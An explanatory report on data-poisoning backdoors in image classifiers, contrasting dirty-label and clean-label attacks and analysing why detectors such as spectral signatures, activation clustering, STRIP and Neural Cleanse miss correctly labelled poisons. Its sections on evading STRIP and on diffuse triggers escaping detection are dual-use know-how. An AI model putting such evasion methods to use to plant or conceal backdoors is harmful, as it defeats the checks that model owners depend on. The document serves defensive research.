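# Why backdoor detectors built for mislabelled data miss clean-label manipulation

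## Wrong labels, correct labels and how detection is scored

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects, so testing it on ordinary inputs does not reveal the backdoor.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the best-known early example in *BadNets*, using a network that classifies handwritten digits. They picked training images at random, made copies with one or a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner, labelled the copies as a different digit, and retrained the network on the enlarged set. They tested the single-pixel version on all 90 ordered pairs of digits. In every pair, the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of test images with that pixel, while its error on ordinary images rose by no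 more than 0.17 percentage points. They then repeated the method on traffic signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The altered copies are poisons, meaning training examples that an attacker has changed or added. The target class is the one the attacker wants as output (speed-limit signs), and the source class is the one whose inputs the attacker wants misclassified (stop signs). Some attacks have a single source class, while others work on inputs from any class. BadNets is a dirty-label attack because the labels of its poisons do not match their content. For example, a picture of a 7 is labelled 3, and anyone who looks through the 3s can see the error.

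Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, described a clean-label attack, which alters training images but leaves their labels correct. They added a faint ramp of brightness, rising from left to right, to 30% of the 3s in the same collection of digits and kept the label "3". When they added the ramp to other digits at test time, the network classified most of them as 3s. For four other target digits, again with 30% of the class altered, the attack worked on 49% to 73% of test images, and on 87% to 92% when the ramp was stronger at test time than in training.

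"Clean-label" has two definitions. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, require that every poisoned example appear correctly labelled to a human. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker does not control the labels, as when someone submits a file to a malware database and antivirus software labels it. The two definitions usually agree, but an attacker who controls the labels may still leave them correct. This report uses the first definition from here on, because detection depends on how the data appears.

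An attacker can change images, labels or both, and some attacks fit neither category. The "mixed-label" attack in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) puts the trigger on some relabelled images and some correctly labelled ones, which keeps the trigger from working on classes that the attacker wants left alone. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) study FLIP, which does the reverse of a clean-label attack by changing only labels and no images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, 1,500 wrong labels among 50,000 made a model classify 99.7% of triggered source-class images as the target class.

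In the threat model used here, the attacker alters data and the defender trains the model. Gu and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, a contractor who trains the network and returns it finished, and who can adjust the learning rate or even set the weights by hand. An attacker who only alters data suits clean-label work, because a correctly labelled poison can enter a dataset through a public website and an honest annotator. Barni and colleagues assume this attacker knows nothing about the model, while Turner and colleagues assume the attacker knows the architecture and training procedure. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class or whether an attack has taken place, but some detectors require a trusted set, a small collection of examples known to be unaltered.

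### Three kinds of clean-label manipulation

In a visible-trigger attack, the poisons contain the trigger, as with the ramp on the 3s, even if it is too faint for a person to notice. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) introduced the hidden-trigger attack, in which the poisons contain no trigger and the attacker does not show it until test time. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) studies triggerless targeted poisoning, in which there is no trigger and the model misclassifies one unaltered input that the attacker chose in advance.

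The hidden-trigger and triggerless attacks both work through the model's representation of an image, meaning the vector of internal activations that the model computes for it, usually taken from a late layer. The attacker adjusts a correctly labelled image, by amounts too small to see, until its representation lies close to that of something else: a source-class image bearing the trigger in the first case, the chosen victim image in the second. Both began as attacks on models that reuse a pretrained network. When only the last layer was retrained, a single poison was enough for Shafahi and colleagues in all 1,099 of their trials; with every layer retrained they needed about 50 poisons and succeeded at most 60% of the time. *MetaPoison* (2020) later extended triggerless poisoning to networks trained from scratch, and Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, did the same for hidden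 triggers. (A trap for anyone reading the originals: Shafahi and colleagues use "target" for the image that gets misclassified, so their target class is the class it is taken from, the reverse of backdoor usage.)

### Where detection can act

A defender can examine the training set, the finished model, or the inputs the model receives in use. Of the three detectors central to this subject, Spectral Signatures examines training examples, using representations from a model trained on them; Neural Cleanse examines the finished model; and STRIP examines inputs at deployment.

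Where a detector can find evidence depends on the kind of attack. A visible trigger leaves evidence in the training images, in the finished model's response to it, and in the inputs at deployment. If the trigger is hidden, searching the training images for a repeated pattern will not find it, but their representations may still be odd, and the finished model and the triggered inputs can still be examined. Triggerless poisoning has no trigger in any of these places, so methods that reconstruct triggers or recognise triggered inputs cannot catch it even in principle, and the training set is the main source of evidence. When these methods miss a triggerless attack, the failure is little evidence about the effect of correct labels, because they would also miss a triggerless attack with wrong labels.

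### Scoring detectors and attacks

The true positive rate is the share of poisons that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags by mistake. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and applied it to a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which were dirty-label poisons. They then ranked the images by how poorly their labels matched the classifier's predictions. The 300 worst matches included about 20 of the 100 poisons and 280 of the 49,900 clean images, which gives a true positive rate of about 20% and a false positive rate of roughly 0.6%. When poisons are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flagged images are clean, as about 14 in every 15 were here.

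The unit being counted also depends on where detection takes place. A training-set detector is scored on training examples, a deployment detector on incoming inputs, and a detector of backdoored models on whole models, with one verdict per model. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and tested a selection of the methods. Its test of model detectors used ten poisoned models, so each verdict moved the detection rate by ten percentage points. A 90% rate from that test is not equivalent to a 90% rate from counting flagged images.

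Many detectors produce a score and let the user choose the cut-off, which trades one rate against the other. Papers often summarise this trade-off with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poison scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can be a misleading guide to how well a detector weakens an attack. Dey and Islam compared two ways of finding FLIP's wrong labels, deleted the examples each one flagged, and retrained the model. One method had the higher AUROC on two of four class pairs, but on the pair in which the attacker turns dogs into cats, its attack success after retraining was 2.6 times that of the other method.

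Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. In the notation of Turner and colleagues, with *f* for the model, *T(x)* for input *x* with the trigger applied, *y* for its true class and *t* for the target class:

Pr[ *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t* | *y* ≠ *t* ]

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), omits the condition on the right from this measure. Without it, a flawless model with no backdoor would score 10% on a test set of ten equal classes, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. Even with the condition, a model with no backdoor can score above zero because it confuses similar classes. Dey and Islam applied the trigger to images from a single source class and gave them to models trained on clean labels. The models classified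 0.1% of trucks as deer, but 6.1% of dogs as cats.

A detector's failure to find anything matters less when the attack itself failed. Abad and colleagues make this allowance for their own results on handwritten digits, where a low detection rate was reasonable because the clean-label attack they used, Narcissus, hardly worked. Since clean-label attacks tend to be weaker than dirty-label ones, a reported miss needs the attack's success rate beside it. For a defence that changes the model, the results also need to include clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs classified correctly, because a defence can lower the attack success rate simply by ruining the model. Abad and colleagues found clean accuracy reported for fewer than half of the defences they reviewed.

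### Poison rates and their base

The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisons. It can be calculated over the whole dataset or over a single class, so it means little unless the base is stated. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images in ten classes of 5,000. If an attacker alters 250 images of one class, the poison rate is 0.5% of the dataset but 5% of the class. A reader who overlooks the base could think one attack is ten times the size of another when both alter the same number of images.

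An attack can change the size of the target class, which affects the percentage of poisons in it. Altering 250 of 5,000 bird images in place, as a clean-label attacker does, makes 5% of the class poisons, while relabelling 250 images from other classes as "bird" enlarges the class to 5,250 and makes 4.8% of it poisons. Saha and colleagues add 100 poisons to 800 target-class images and call this about 12.5% of the target data, although it is 11.1% of the resulting 900 images. These differences are small, but they change the mixture of clean and poisoned images that a detector examines when it searches one class at a time.

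Comparing percentages that have different bases causes bigger misunderstandings. Barni and colleagues report that their attack weakens rapidly when they alter less than 20% of the target class. They contrast this with an earlier label-changing attack that needs only 1–4% of samples, but they don't give the base of that second figure. In their own attack, 30% of the 3s is about 1,800 of the 60,000 images in the whole collection, or 3%. Some recent clean-label attacks need very few poisons on either base. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached an attack success rate of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10 with 20 altered images, which is 0.04% of the dataset and 0.4% of the class.

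Class size also limits clean-label attacks in a way it doesn't limit dirty-label ones. A clean-label attacker with one target class can poison only the images in that class, while a dirty-label attacker can use images from every other class. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, so poisoning an entire class poisons only 1% of the dataset. Abad and colleagues hit this limit when they tried to test Narcissus at the rates they used for other attacks, which went up to 20%. A comparison at "5% poisoning" on such data either leaves out the clean-label attack or gives it fewer poisons, and a detector may then miss it only because there are fewer poisons to find.

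### The question

Papers usually claim that correct labels make poisoned data harder to detect. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, is typical in describing data-cleaning methods that rely on label inconsistencies or anomalous label distributions as less effective against clean-label poisons. For such methods, the claim is close to true by definition. The ranking that Turner and colleagues used to find 20 poisons in 300 images measured disagreement between label and content, and a correct label removes most of that disagreement.

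The three detectors named above are a harder case. Spectral signatures uses the training labels only to sort examples into classes, then searches each class for members that do not belong. STRIP and Neural Cleanse do not use training labels. STRIP needs the model, the incoming input and some clean images to mix with it, and Neural Cleanse needs the model and a trusted set. If correct labels make either method fail, they must do so indirectly, by changing what the model learned from the poisoned examples.

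The narrower question is how much of a detector's signal disappears, and at which step, when only the agreement between label and content changes and the trigger, the number of poisons and the training procedure stay fixed. Published attacks seldom allow a direct answer, because a clean-label attacker usually also picks a fainter trigger or a different number of poisons. Most of what is known about the detectors also comes from dirty-label attacks, which are easier to detect. Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of defences had been tested only against these attacks.

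## Detectors that search a class for out-of-place examples

Loss filtering, activation clustering and spectral signatures all search the training set for examples that do not fit their labels. Loss filtering compares each label with the image's content. Activation clustering looks for a second group inside each class, and the spectral signatures method looks for examples that lie unusually far from the rest of their class in one direction. A method that depends less on a mismatch between label and content might keep more of its signal when every label is correct.

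### Loss filtering

The loss filter is the ranking with which Turner and colleagues found about 20 of 100 dirty-label poisons among 300 images. They built it to show how easily a defender could notice such poisons, and scored each image by the loss of their trusted classifier. Loss measures how badly a prediction fits a label. In its most common form, cross-entropy, it is the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the classifier gives to label *y* for image *x*:

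loss(*x*, *y*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a photograph of a truck and labels it "bird". The classifier was not trained on the trigger, so it still classifies the photograph as a truck and might give "bird" a probability of 1%, which makes the loss 4.6. A real bird that it recognises with 90% confidence has a loss of 0.1. Almost all of this difference comes from the wrong label. If an annotator had labelled the same truck "bird" by accident, without any trigger, its loss would be about the same, so the filter is detecting labelling errors.

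The ranking helps a great deal, since a random 300 images would have included fewer than one poison on average, but a person still has to look through the high-loss images and notice the trucks labelled as birds. Deleting the 20 poisons would leave 80 in the data, and Turner and colleagues found that about 75 were enough to plant this kind of backdoor in CIFAR-10. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry wrote in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the paper, that even "fairly rudimentary data filtering" can detect such attacks. That is fair if detection means alerting someone to the attack, but the filter does not remove all the poisons.

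A correct label doesn't always keep a poison's loss low, but it does make the poison harder to spot by inspection. If an attacker only stamps a trigger on a bird image and leaves the label alone, the classifier still recognises a bird and the loss stays low. One version of the clean-label attack designed by Turner and colleagues alters each poison to raise the loss of an independently trained classifier, because a model is more likely to rely on the trigger when the image is otherwise hard to classify. These poisons could therefore also score highly on the filter. Even so, Turner and colleagues found no clearly mislabelled images among the 20 highest-loss poisons from each of their attacks, so a person inspecting them would have little to notice.

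The filter also needs trusted data, because a model trained on the poisons learns to fit them. Turner and colleagues tracked the loss of their clean-label poisons during training and found it similar to that of clean images, and often much lower. It stayed high only when they removed the trigger. The supplementary material of *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence that instead treats an unusually fast drop in loss early in training as a sign of poison. A defender without trusted images can't rely on high loss, and has to look at how the model reaches its answers.

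### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a method that needs no trusted set. They reasoned that a poisoned network recognises a real speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, but puts a triggered stop sign in the same class because it detects the features of a stop sign together with the trigger. The network's internal activations should therefore differ between the two signs even though its output is the same.

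The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. The defender then separates the activations by class and compresses each example's activations to about ten numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides each class into two clusters, assigning each example to the cluster with the nearest centre.

K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poisons, so the defender still has to judge them. Chen and colleagues offered three ways to do this:

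- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without one of the clusters, then use it to classify the examples left out. Divide the number that it assigns to their given label by the number that it assigns to the most common other class. A ratio below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned.
- **Relative size.** Clean classes tend to split fairly evenly, while poisons form a small cluster of their own. The defender sets a maximum plausible share of poisons and suspects any cluster smaller than that.
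- **Silhouette score.** This standard measure is high when two clusters are compact and far apart. Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, with the smaller cluster as the suspect.

Of the three tests, reclassification depends most clearly on the wrong label. A network that has never trained on the triggered stop signs should classify them as stop signs, which shows that the label "speed limit" is wrong. If the poisons were correctly labelled speed-limit signs, the new network would usually agree with the label and the test would not flag them, unless the attacker had altered the images enough to confuse the network. The other two tests would still work on correctly labelled poisons if they formed a small, distinct cluster.

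Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. For the digits, they put a small pattern of inverted pixels in the corner and raised the label by one, so a 3 with the pattern was labelled "4" and a 9 was labelled "0". With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering correctly classified 99.97% of examples as poisoned or clean. Clustering made no errors on traffic signs, where poisons made up 15% or 33% of the class, or on film reviews labelled negative, 10% of which were positive reviews ending in the made-up signature "travelerthehorse".

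They also applied the three ways of judging clusters to ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. The ranges they found were:

| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification ratio | 0 to 0.13 | 3.54 to 315.5 |
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Of the three ways of judging the clusters, reclassification separated the two versions by a wide margin, relative size barely separated them, and the silhouette scores overlapped. Chen and colleagues recommended reclassification as the best of the three, but it also depends the most on wrong labels.

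Chen and colleagues worried that clustering might split a varied class into its natural subgroups and miss the poisons. They merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and added triggered 4s, 5s and 6s to it, and the method still sorted 99.9% of examples correctly. They explained that poisons mostly resemble their source class. A network with a working backdoor must still distinguish ordinary 4s from ordinary 7s, so it keeps their representations apart, and the triggered 4s stay close to the ordinary 4s. Training had not required the network to distinguish 7s from 8s once they shared a label, and their representations overlapped much more.

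On this account, the signal comes indirectly from the wrong label. A triggered 7 that keeps the label "7" resembles the rest of its class and has no other class to stay close to. Only the trigger, or other changes the attacker made to the image, could set it apart.

All these tests used easily separated data and many poisons. Chen and colleagues could not plant a backdoor in the traffic-sign network when poisons made up 10% or less of the class, so they had no detection results at those levels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images, leave poisoned and clean representations poorly separated. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, tested clustering against that attack, using trucks labelled "deer". They made the task easier by revealing which cluster held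 the larger share of poisons, and removed one and a half times as many images as there were poisons. Clustering caught 375 of 500 poisons, but only 54 of 250 and 11 of 125, even though the labels were equally wrong in all three cases.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also search representations one class at a time, but they rank the examples instead of dividing them into clusters. They assume that a poisoned class contains "a large number of clean, correctly labelled inputs" and "a small number of corrupted, mislabelled inputs". The wrong label is thus part of their description of the problem, although no step of the calculation checks whether a label is right. The method works as follows:

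1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take the *n* examples that share one label and compute the representation *R*(*xᵢ*) of each.
3. Compute the mean of these representations, *R̂*, and subtract it from each one. The results form the rows of a matrix *M*.
4. Find the top right singular vector of *M*, written *v*. This is the direction, of length 1, along which the representations in the class vary most.
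5. Give each example an outlier score, the square of its distance from the mean along that direction: *τᵢ* = ((*R*(*xᵢ*) − *R̂*) · *v*)².
6. Delete the 1.5*ε* examples with the highest scores, where *ε* is the largest number of poisons that the defender thinks the dataset contains.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

Suppose an attacker adds 500 triggered planes to a class of 5,000 birds. If the network represents the planes as a group some distance from the birds, the gap between the groups stretches the class in one direction. When the gap is wide enough relative to the spread within each group, *v* points roughly along it and the planes get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues proved a version of this claim, in which the required gap grows as the poisons become rarer.

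The size of a singular value indicates how much the class varies along the corresponding direction, so poisons of this kind should raise the largest one. Tran and colleagues measured the singular values of two classes with and without their poisons. When they added triggered planes to the birds, the largest value rose from 1194 to 1613, and when they added triggered cars to the cats, it rose from 1017 to 1884. The second and third values in the poisoned bird class were 1207 and 1130, close to the first and second values in the clean class, 1194 and 1116. The cats showed much the same pattern. The poisons seem to have introduced one new, dominant direction and left the natural variation of the class in place below it.

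These measurements do not show how much of the new direction comes from the wrong label, because the added images had a trigger and were also planes rather than birds. Separating the two effects would require a third measurement, on a class containing the same number of correctly labelled birds with the trigger.

Tran and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 with a residual network, a standard design for image recognition. They chose eight pairs of source and target classes, four by hand and four at random, and used a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger, with random positions and colours. They added 250 or 500 poisons, equal to 5% or 10% of the clean images in the target class. The full results for this network cover 36 combinations of trigger, class pair and poison count. Before the defence, the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images assigned to the target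 class, ranged from 74.2% to 99.9%. The defence removed every poison in 20 of the 36 cases and left at most 24 in 15 of the other 16. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% to 93%.

The exception was also the weakest attack, 250 planes labelled as birds, which had succeeded on 74.2% of test images. The detector missed 57 of those poisons, but they were too few to restore the backdoor, and the success rate after retraining was 2.0%. The detector missed the second-largest number of poisons, 24, in the second-weakest attack, which had succeeded on 83.3% of test images. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that the detector responds to what the network has learned about the trigger. If so, a clean-label attack could escape detection partly because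 the network has learned the backdoor poorly.

Like Chen and colleagues, Tran and colleagues checked whether variety within a class would hide the poisons. They merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and added triggered cars. The method removed all the cars in every case, and when they reversed the attack by labelling triggered pets as cars, it left at most six of them. The method failed when they ran it on raw pixels. Chen and colleagues had a similar result with digits, where clustering the pixels sorted only 58.6% of the examples correctly. Both methods therefore need a network that has already learned to treat the poisons differently.

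The two papers differ on why the network learns to do so. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the content of the poisons, which resembles the source class, while Tran and colleagues attribute it to the trigger. A pattern that predicts the target label by itself is useful to a classifier, so training should amplify it until it dominates the representation. Tran and colleagues also connect this to the wrong label, because the trigger makes the network output a label that the rest of the image contradicts.

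If the signal comes from content that belongs to another class, correct labels should remove most of it. If it comes from the trigger, some of it should survive a successful clean-label attack, because that attack also needs the network to depend on the trigger. The original experiments could not distinguish between the two explanations, because every poison in both papers combined a trigger with content from another class.

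### What the defender has to guess

Spectral signatures deletes the highest-scoring examples from every class, even in a clean dataset, so its output does not show whether an attack has taken place. The number it deletes depends entirely on the defender's estimate of *ε*. With an estimate of 250 for CIFAR-10, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of these must be clean, a false positive rate of about 7% even if the detector catches every poison. If the estimate is far too low, some poisons remain even when they all score higher than the clean images.

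Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, object that the method requires the defender to know both the share of poisons and the target class. The published algorithm can run without knowing the target class, but it then deletes examples from every class. A defender who wants to spare the clean classes has to identify the target first, and Hayase and colleagues added a separate procedure for this. The defender also has to choose a layer. Tran and colleagues reported results for the second-to-last residual unit because the method removed the most poisons there on average, which a defender facing an unknown attack could not measure.

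Activation clustering requires fewer exact numbers. Treating the smaller cluster as suspect assumes that poisons make up less than half of a class, and the size test needs a tighter limit than that. For large comparisons, Wu and colleagues replaced such guesses with fixed settings, using ten dimensions for activation clustering and an 85th-percentile cut-off for spectral signatures, regardless of the number of poisons. This is more realistic than giving the detector the true count, but it makes the results depend partly on how well one setting suits each attack.

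Spectral signatures can miss poisons even when given the true count. Hayase and colleagues supplied that count when they tested the detector against the single-pixel attack, with trucks labelled "deer". It removed 471 of 500 poisons, 103 of 250 and none of 125. With 125 poisons, every image it deleted was clean, and the attack success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining, though some of that rise may be chance because each condition had only one training run. In nine other pairs of classes, with 500 poisons each, it removed between 195 and 491. Hayase and colleagues attribute such misses to natural variation within the class, which can exceed the variation that the poisons add and turn the top singular vector away from them.

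Changing the trigger had an even larger effect than changing the class pair. When Hayase and colleagues replaced the single pixel with a faint wave pattern across the whole image, again using 500 trucks labelled "deer", spectral signatures removed 19 poisons instead of 471. The attack still worked on 98% of triggered images after retraining.

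## Detectors that search for the trigger: STRIP and Neural Cleanse

STRIP and Neural Cleanse both test a trained network for a trigger that overrides everything else in the input. STRIP blends other images into an incoming image and checks whether the network's confidence in its prediction stays high. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that makes the network assign images of every kind to one class. Because neither method uses the training labels, they can't detect that a label is wrong.

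Wrong labels can still matter because they help train a network to let the trigger override the rest of the image. If an attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a truck and labels it "bird", the network can fit that label only by giving the trigger more weight than the truck or by memorising the image. When the picture does show a bird, the network can fit the label without using the trigger. Correct labels might therefore leave the network with a backdoor that works on ordinary images but is too weak for these detectors to find.

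### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on the trigger working on any image, which attackers usually want. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits and outputs "7" whenever an image has a white square in the bottom right corner. If a defender blends an ordinary 8 with a 5, then with a 3, then with a 0, the output tends to change, but if the 8 has the square, the output is "7" every time.

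The defender needs a small set of clean images and the network's output probabilities, but not its weights or its training data. For each incoming image *x*, the method works as follows:

1. Draw *N* clean images at random and blend each one with *x*.
2. Run the blends through the network and record *yₙᵢ*, the probability that it gives to class *i* for blend *n*.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, and take the average: *H*(*x*) = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *yₙᵢ* log₂ *yₙᵢ*.
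4. Flag *x* if *H*(*x*) is at or below a threshold.

In a ten-class task, a prediction that gives 99% to one class and divides the rest equally among the other nine has an entropy of about 0.11 bits. An even split between two classes gives 1 bit, and an even split among all ten gives about 3.32. An image therefore scores about 0.11 if a trigger keeps every blend at 99% for the target class, while a clean image scores about 1 if the network's predictions for its blends are split roughly evenly between two classes.

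Gao and colleagues explain STRIP by how much the network's answers change from blend to blend, but the formula measures the network's uncertainty about each blend. If a network classified one blend as a 5 and the next as a 3, both with high confidence, the clean image behind them would get a low score and STRIP would flag it by mistake. For STRIP to work, blending must therefore make the network uncertain about clean images and leave the trigger's effect intact.

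To set the threshold, the defender measures the entropy of clean images, fits a normal distribution to the results and picks a value that only a small share of clean images, such as 1%, should fall below. This sets the expected false positive rate without any triggered examples.

All the original STRIP tests used dirty-label attacks. In one, Gao and colleagues put a nine-pixel square on 600 training digits and labelled them all "7". The trained network then classified 99.86% of triggered digits as "7". To score 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, they blended each with 100 others. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the square. It missed no triggered images in four other tests on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, where the attack worked on every triggered image. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests, the lowest entropy among clean images was 0.029 bits, while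 the highest among triggered images was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit.

Counting misses can also overstate their importance. Gao and colleagues examined triggered images that STRIP had missed in a further test and found that most no longer caused a misclassification either. If a trigger was too weak to hold its class when the image was blended with others, it was often too weak to change the classification of the unblended image.

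STRIP detected both faint and large triggers. Gao and colleagues made a small trigger 90% transparent, and the attack still worked on 99.93% of images. STRIP missed 0.10% of these at a false positive rate of 0.5%. They also blended a Hello Kitty cartoon into the whole image at 70% transparency. STRIP completely separated clean from triggered images, but by a narrow margin. The highest triggered entropy was 0.0024 bits, and the lowest clean entropy was 0.0035 bits.

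An attacker who knows about STRIP can train the model so that triggered images no longer produce low entropy. Gao and colleagues did this by blending each poisoned image with ten other images, giving the blends random labels and adding them to the training data. The attack still worked on 99.95% of images, and the entropies of clean and triggered images became similar. However, the entropy of clean images rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum, which a defender could notice. A clean-label attacker cannot use this evasion, because most of the random labels are wrong.

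*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended the entropy test beyond images by disturbing each kind of input differently. For text, Gao and colleagues had suggested replacing random words. However, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) applied STRIP to adapters, small sets of added weights that customise a language model, and found that the entropy difference can reverse. A defender who still treated low entropy as suspicious would then flag the wrong cases.

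### Scoring incoming inputs and scoring training data

Gao and colleagues designed STRIP for someone who receives a finished network and never sees the data behind it. Other researchers have since used it to filter training data. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) describe the usual procedure: train a network on the suspect data, let the attack succeed, then use the network's behaviour to score every training example. They include STRIP's entropy among the signals defenders use this way.

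For a dirty-label attack with a visible trigger, the two uses involve much the same images, because the poison and the input at deployment are both trucks with a trigger. In a clean-label attack, the poison is a bird with a trigger, while the input at deployment is still a truck with a trigger. When a defender blends the poison with other images, both the bird and the trigger make the network more likely to predict "bird", which could lower the entropy of its predictions. But if the network relies only weakly on the trigger, the entropy may be similar to that of any other bird image.

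The trigger can also differ between training and deployment. A stronger trigger at test time, as in some of Barni and colleagues' tests, could make the incoming inputs easier to detect than the training examples. Hidden-trigger attacks are the extreme case, because only the incoming inputs contain the trigger. A report that STRIP missed a clean-label attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers specify which images they scored.

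### Neural Cleanse

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) examine the network before anyone uses it. They reason that if adding a small sticker makes the network label any image "bird", then the smallest change that makes it label every image "bird" can be no larger than the sticker. For a class without a backdoor, the smallest such change should be much larger.

The defender tests this for each class *t* in turn, using trusted images. The search looks for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (leave the pixel alone) and 1 (replace it with the pattern). Applying them to an image *x* gives

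*A*(*x*, *m*, Δ) = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

An optimiser adjusts the mask and pattern, the same ones for all images, to minimise

ℓ(*t*, *f*(*A*(*x*, *m*, Δ))) + *λ*|*m*|

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network *f* assigns the altered images to class *t*. The second sums the mask's values, which penalises large changes, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Wang and colleagues adjust *λ* during the search so that the pattern makes *f* assign more than 99% of the images to *t*. The label in the formula is the class under test, and the search never uses the labels of the training data.

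Once every class has a mask, the defender checks whether any is unusually small. Wang and colleagues measure this with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. For a class with mask size *s*:

anomaly index = |*s* − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant expresses the index in standard deviations when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

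Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 60, 64, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78, 82 and 90. The median is 71, and the median distance from it is 7. Multiplying that distance by the constant gives about 10.4. The smallest mask is 59 below the median, so its index is about 5.7 and the defender flags the class.

Now suppose the attacker spreads the trigger over the whole image, and the smallest mask for the target class grows from 12 to 55. The median and the MAD do not change, but the mask is now only 16 below the median, and its index of about 1.5 is too low to be flagged. The target class still has the smallest mask of the ten, but with these sizes the defender flags only masks below about 50.

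Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. They built four of the backdoors by adding a white square covering about 1% of the image and changing the label. Poisoned images made up 10% to 20% of the training data. The other two came from an earlier team that had planted backdoors in already trained face-recognition networks, with triggers covering 7% of the image. The index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one.

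Neural Cleanse classified every network correctly, though only twelve were tested, and it identified the right target class in all six backdoored ones. It did make errors on individual classes, wrongly flagging 23 of the 1,283 people in one face-recognition network and one of the 2,622 in another.

The search sometimes found patterns that differed from the attackers' triggers. In the networks that Wang and colleagues had poisoned, the patterns appeared in the right place and were usually about the right size. In one of the other networks, the original trigger had a mask size of 3,481, but the search found a different-looking pattern of size 311 elsewhere in the image. All the recovered patterns still worked on more than 97.5% of images. Neural Cleanse can therefore detect a large trigger if a smaller pattern has the same effect on the network.

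Trigger reconstruction has held up well. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) review a US intelligence agency's research programme on backdoors, and call methods that reconstruct triggers "arguably the most successful approach" in its competitions, especially as models grew larger. They are much less hopeful about using these methods on large language models, which accept too many possible inputs to search and can respond to triggers as subtle as an abstract concept. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* provides a little evidence to the contrary. A version of Neural Cleanse adapted to text ranked backdoored language-model adapters perfectly, but in a sample of only six.

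### When the assumptions fail

STRIP and Neural Cleanse both require that the attack uses a trigger and that the trigger works on inputs from nearly every class. STRIP also requires the trigger to survive blending with other inputs, and Neural Cleanse requires it to be small. Attackers can break any of these assumptions, whether or not the poisoned data is correctly labelled.

A trigger can work on almost every ordinary image but stop working when the image is blended with another, so STRIP misses it. *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared many attacks and defences on a common platform. Without a defence, its BadNets attack worked on 93% of triggered inputs. STRIP caught only 7% of such inputs at a false positive rate of 5%, barely better than guessing. It caught 91% and 99% of inputs from two attacks that strengthen the backdoor, one by tuning the network and the other by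 tuning the network and trigger together. Pang and colleagues conclude that those triggers dominate the blended images. BadNets uses wrong labels, so correct labels cannot explain the low detection rate. Gao and colleagues reported near-perfect results on similar attacks, and the difference may come from the networks, triggers and training.

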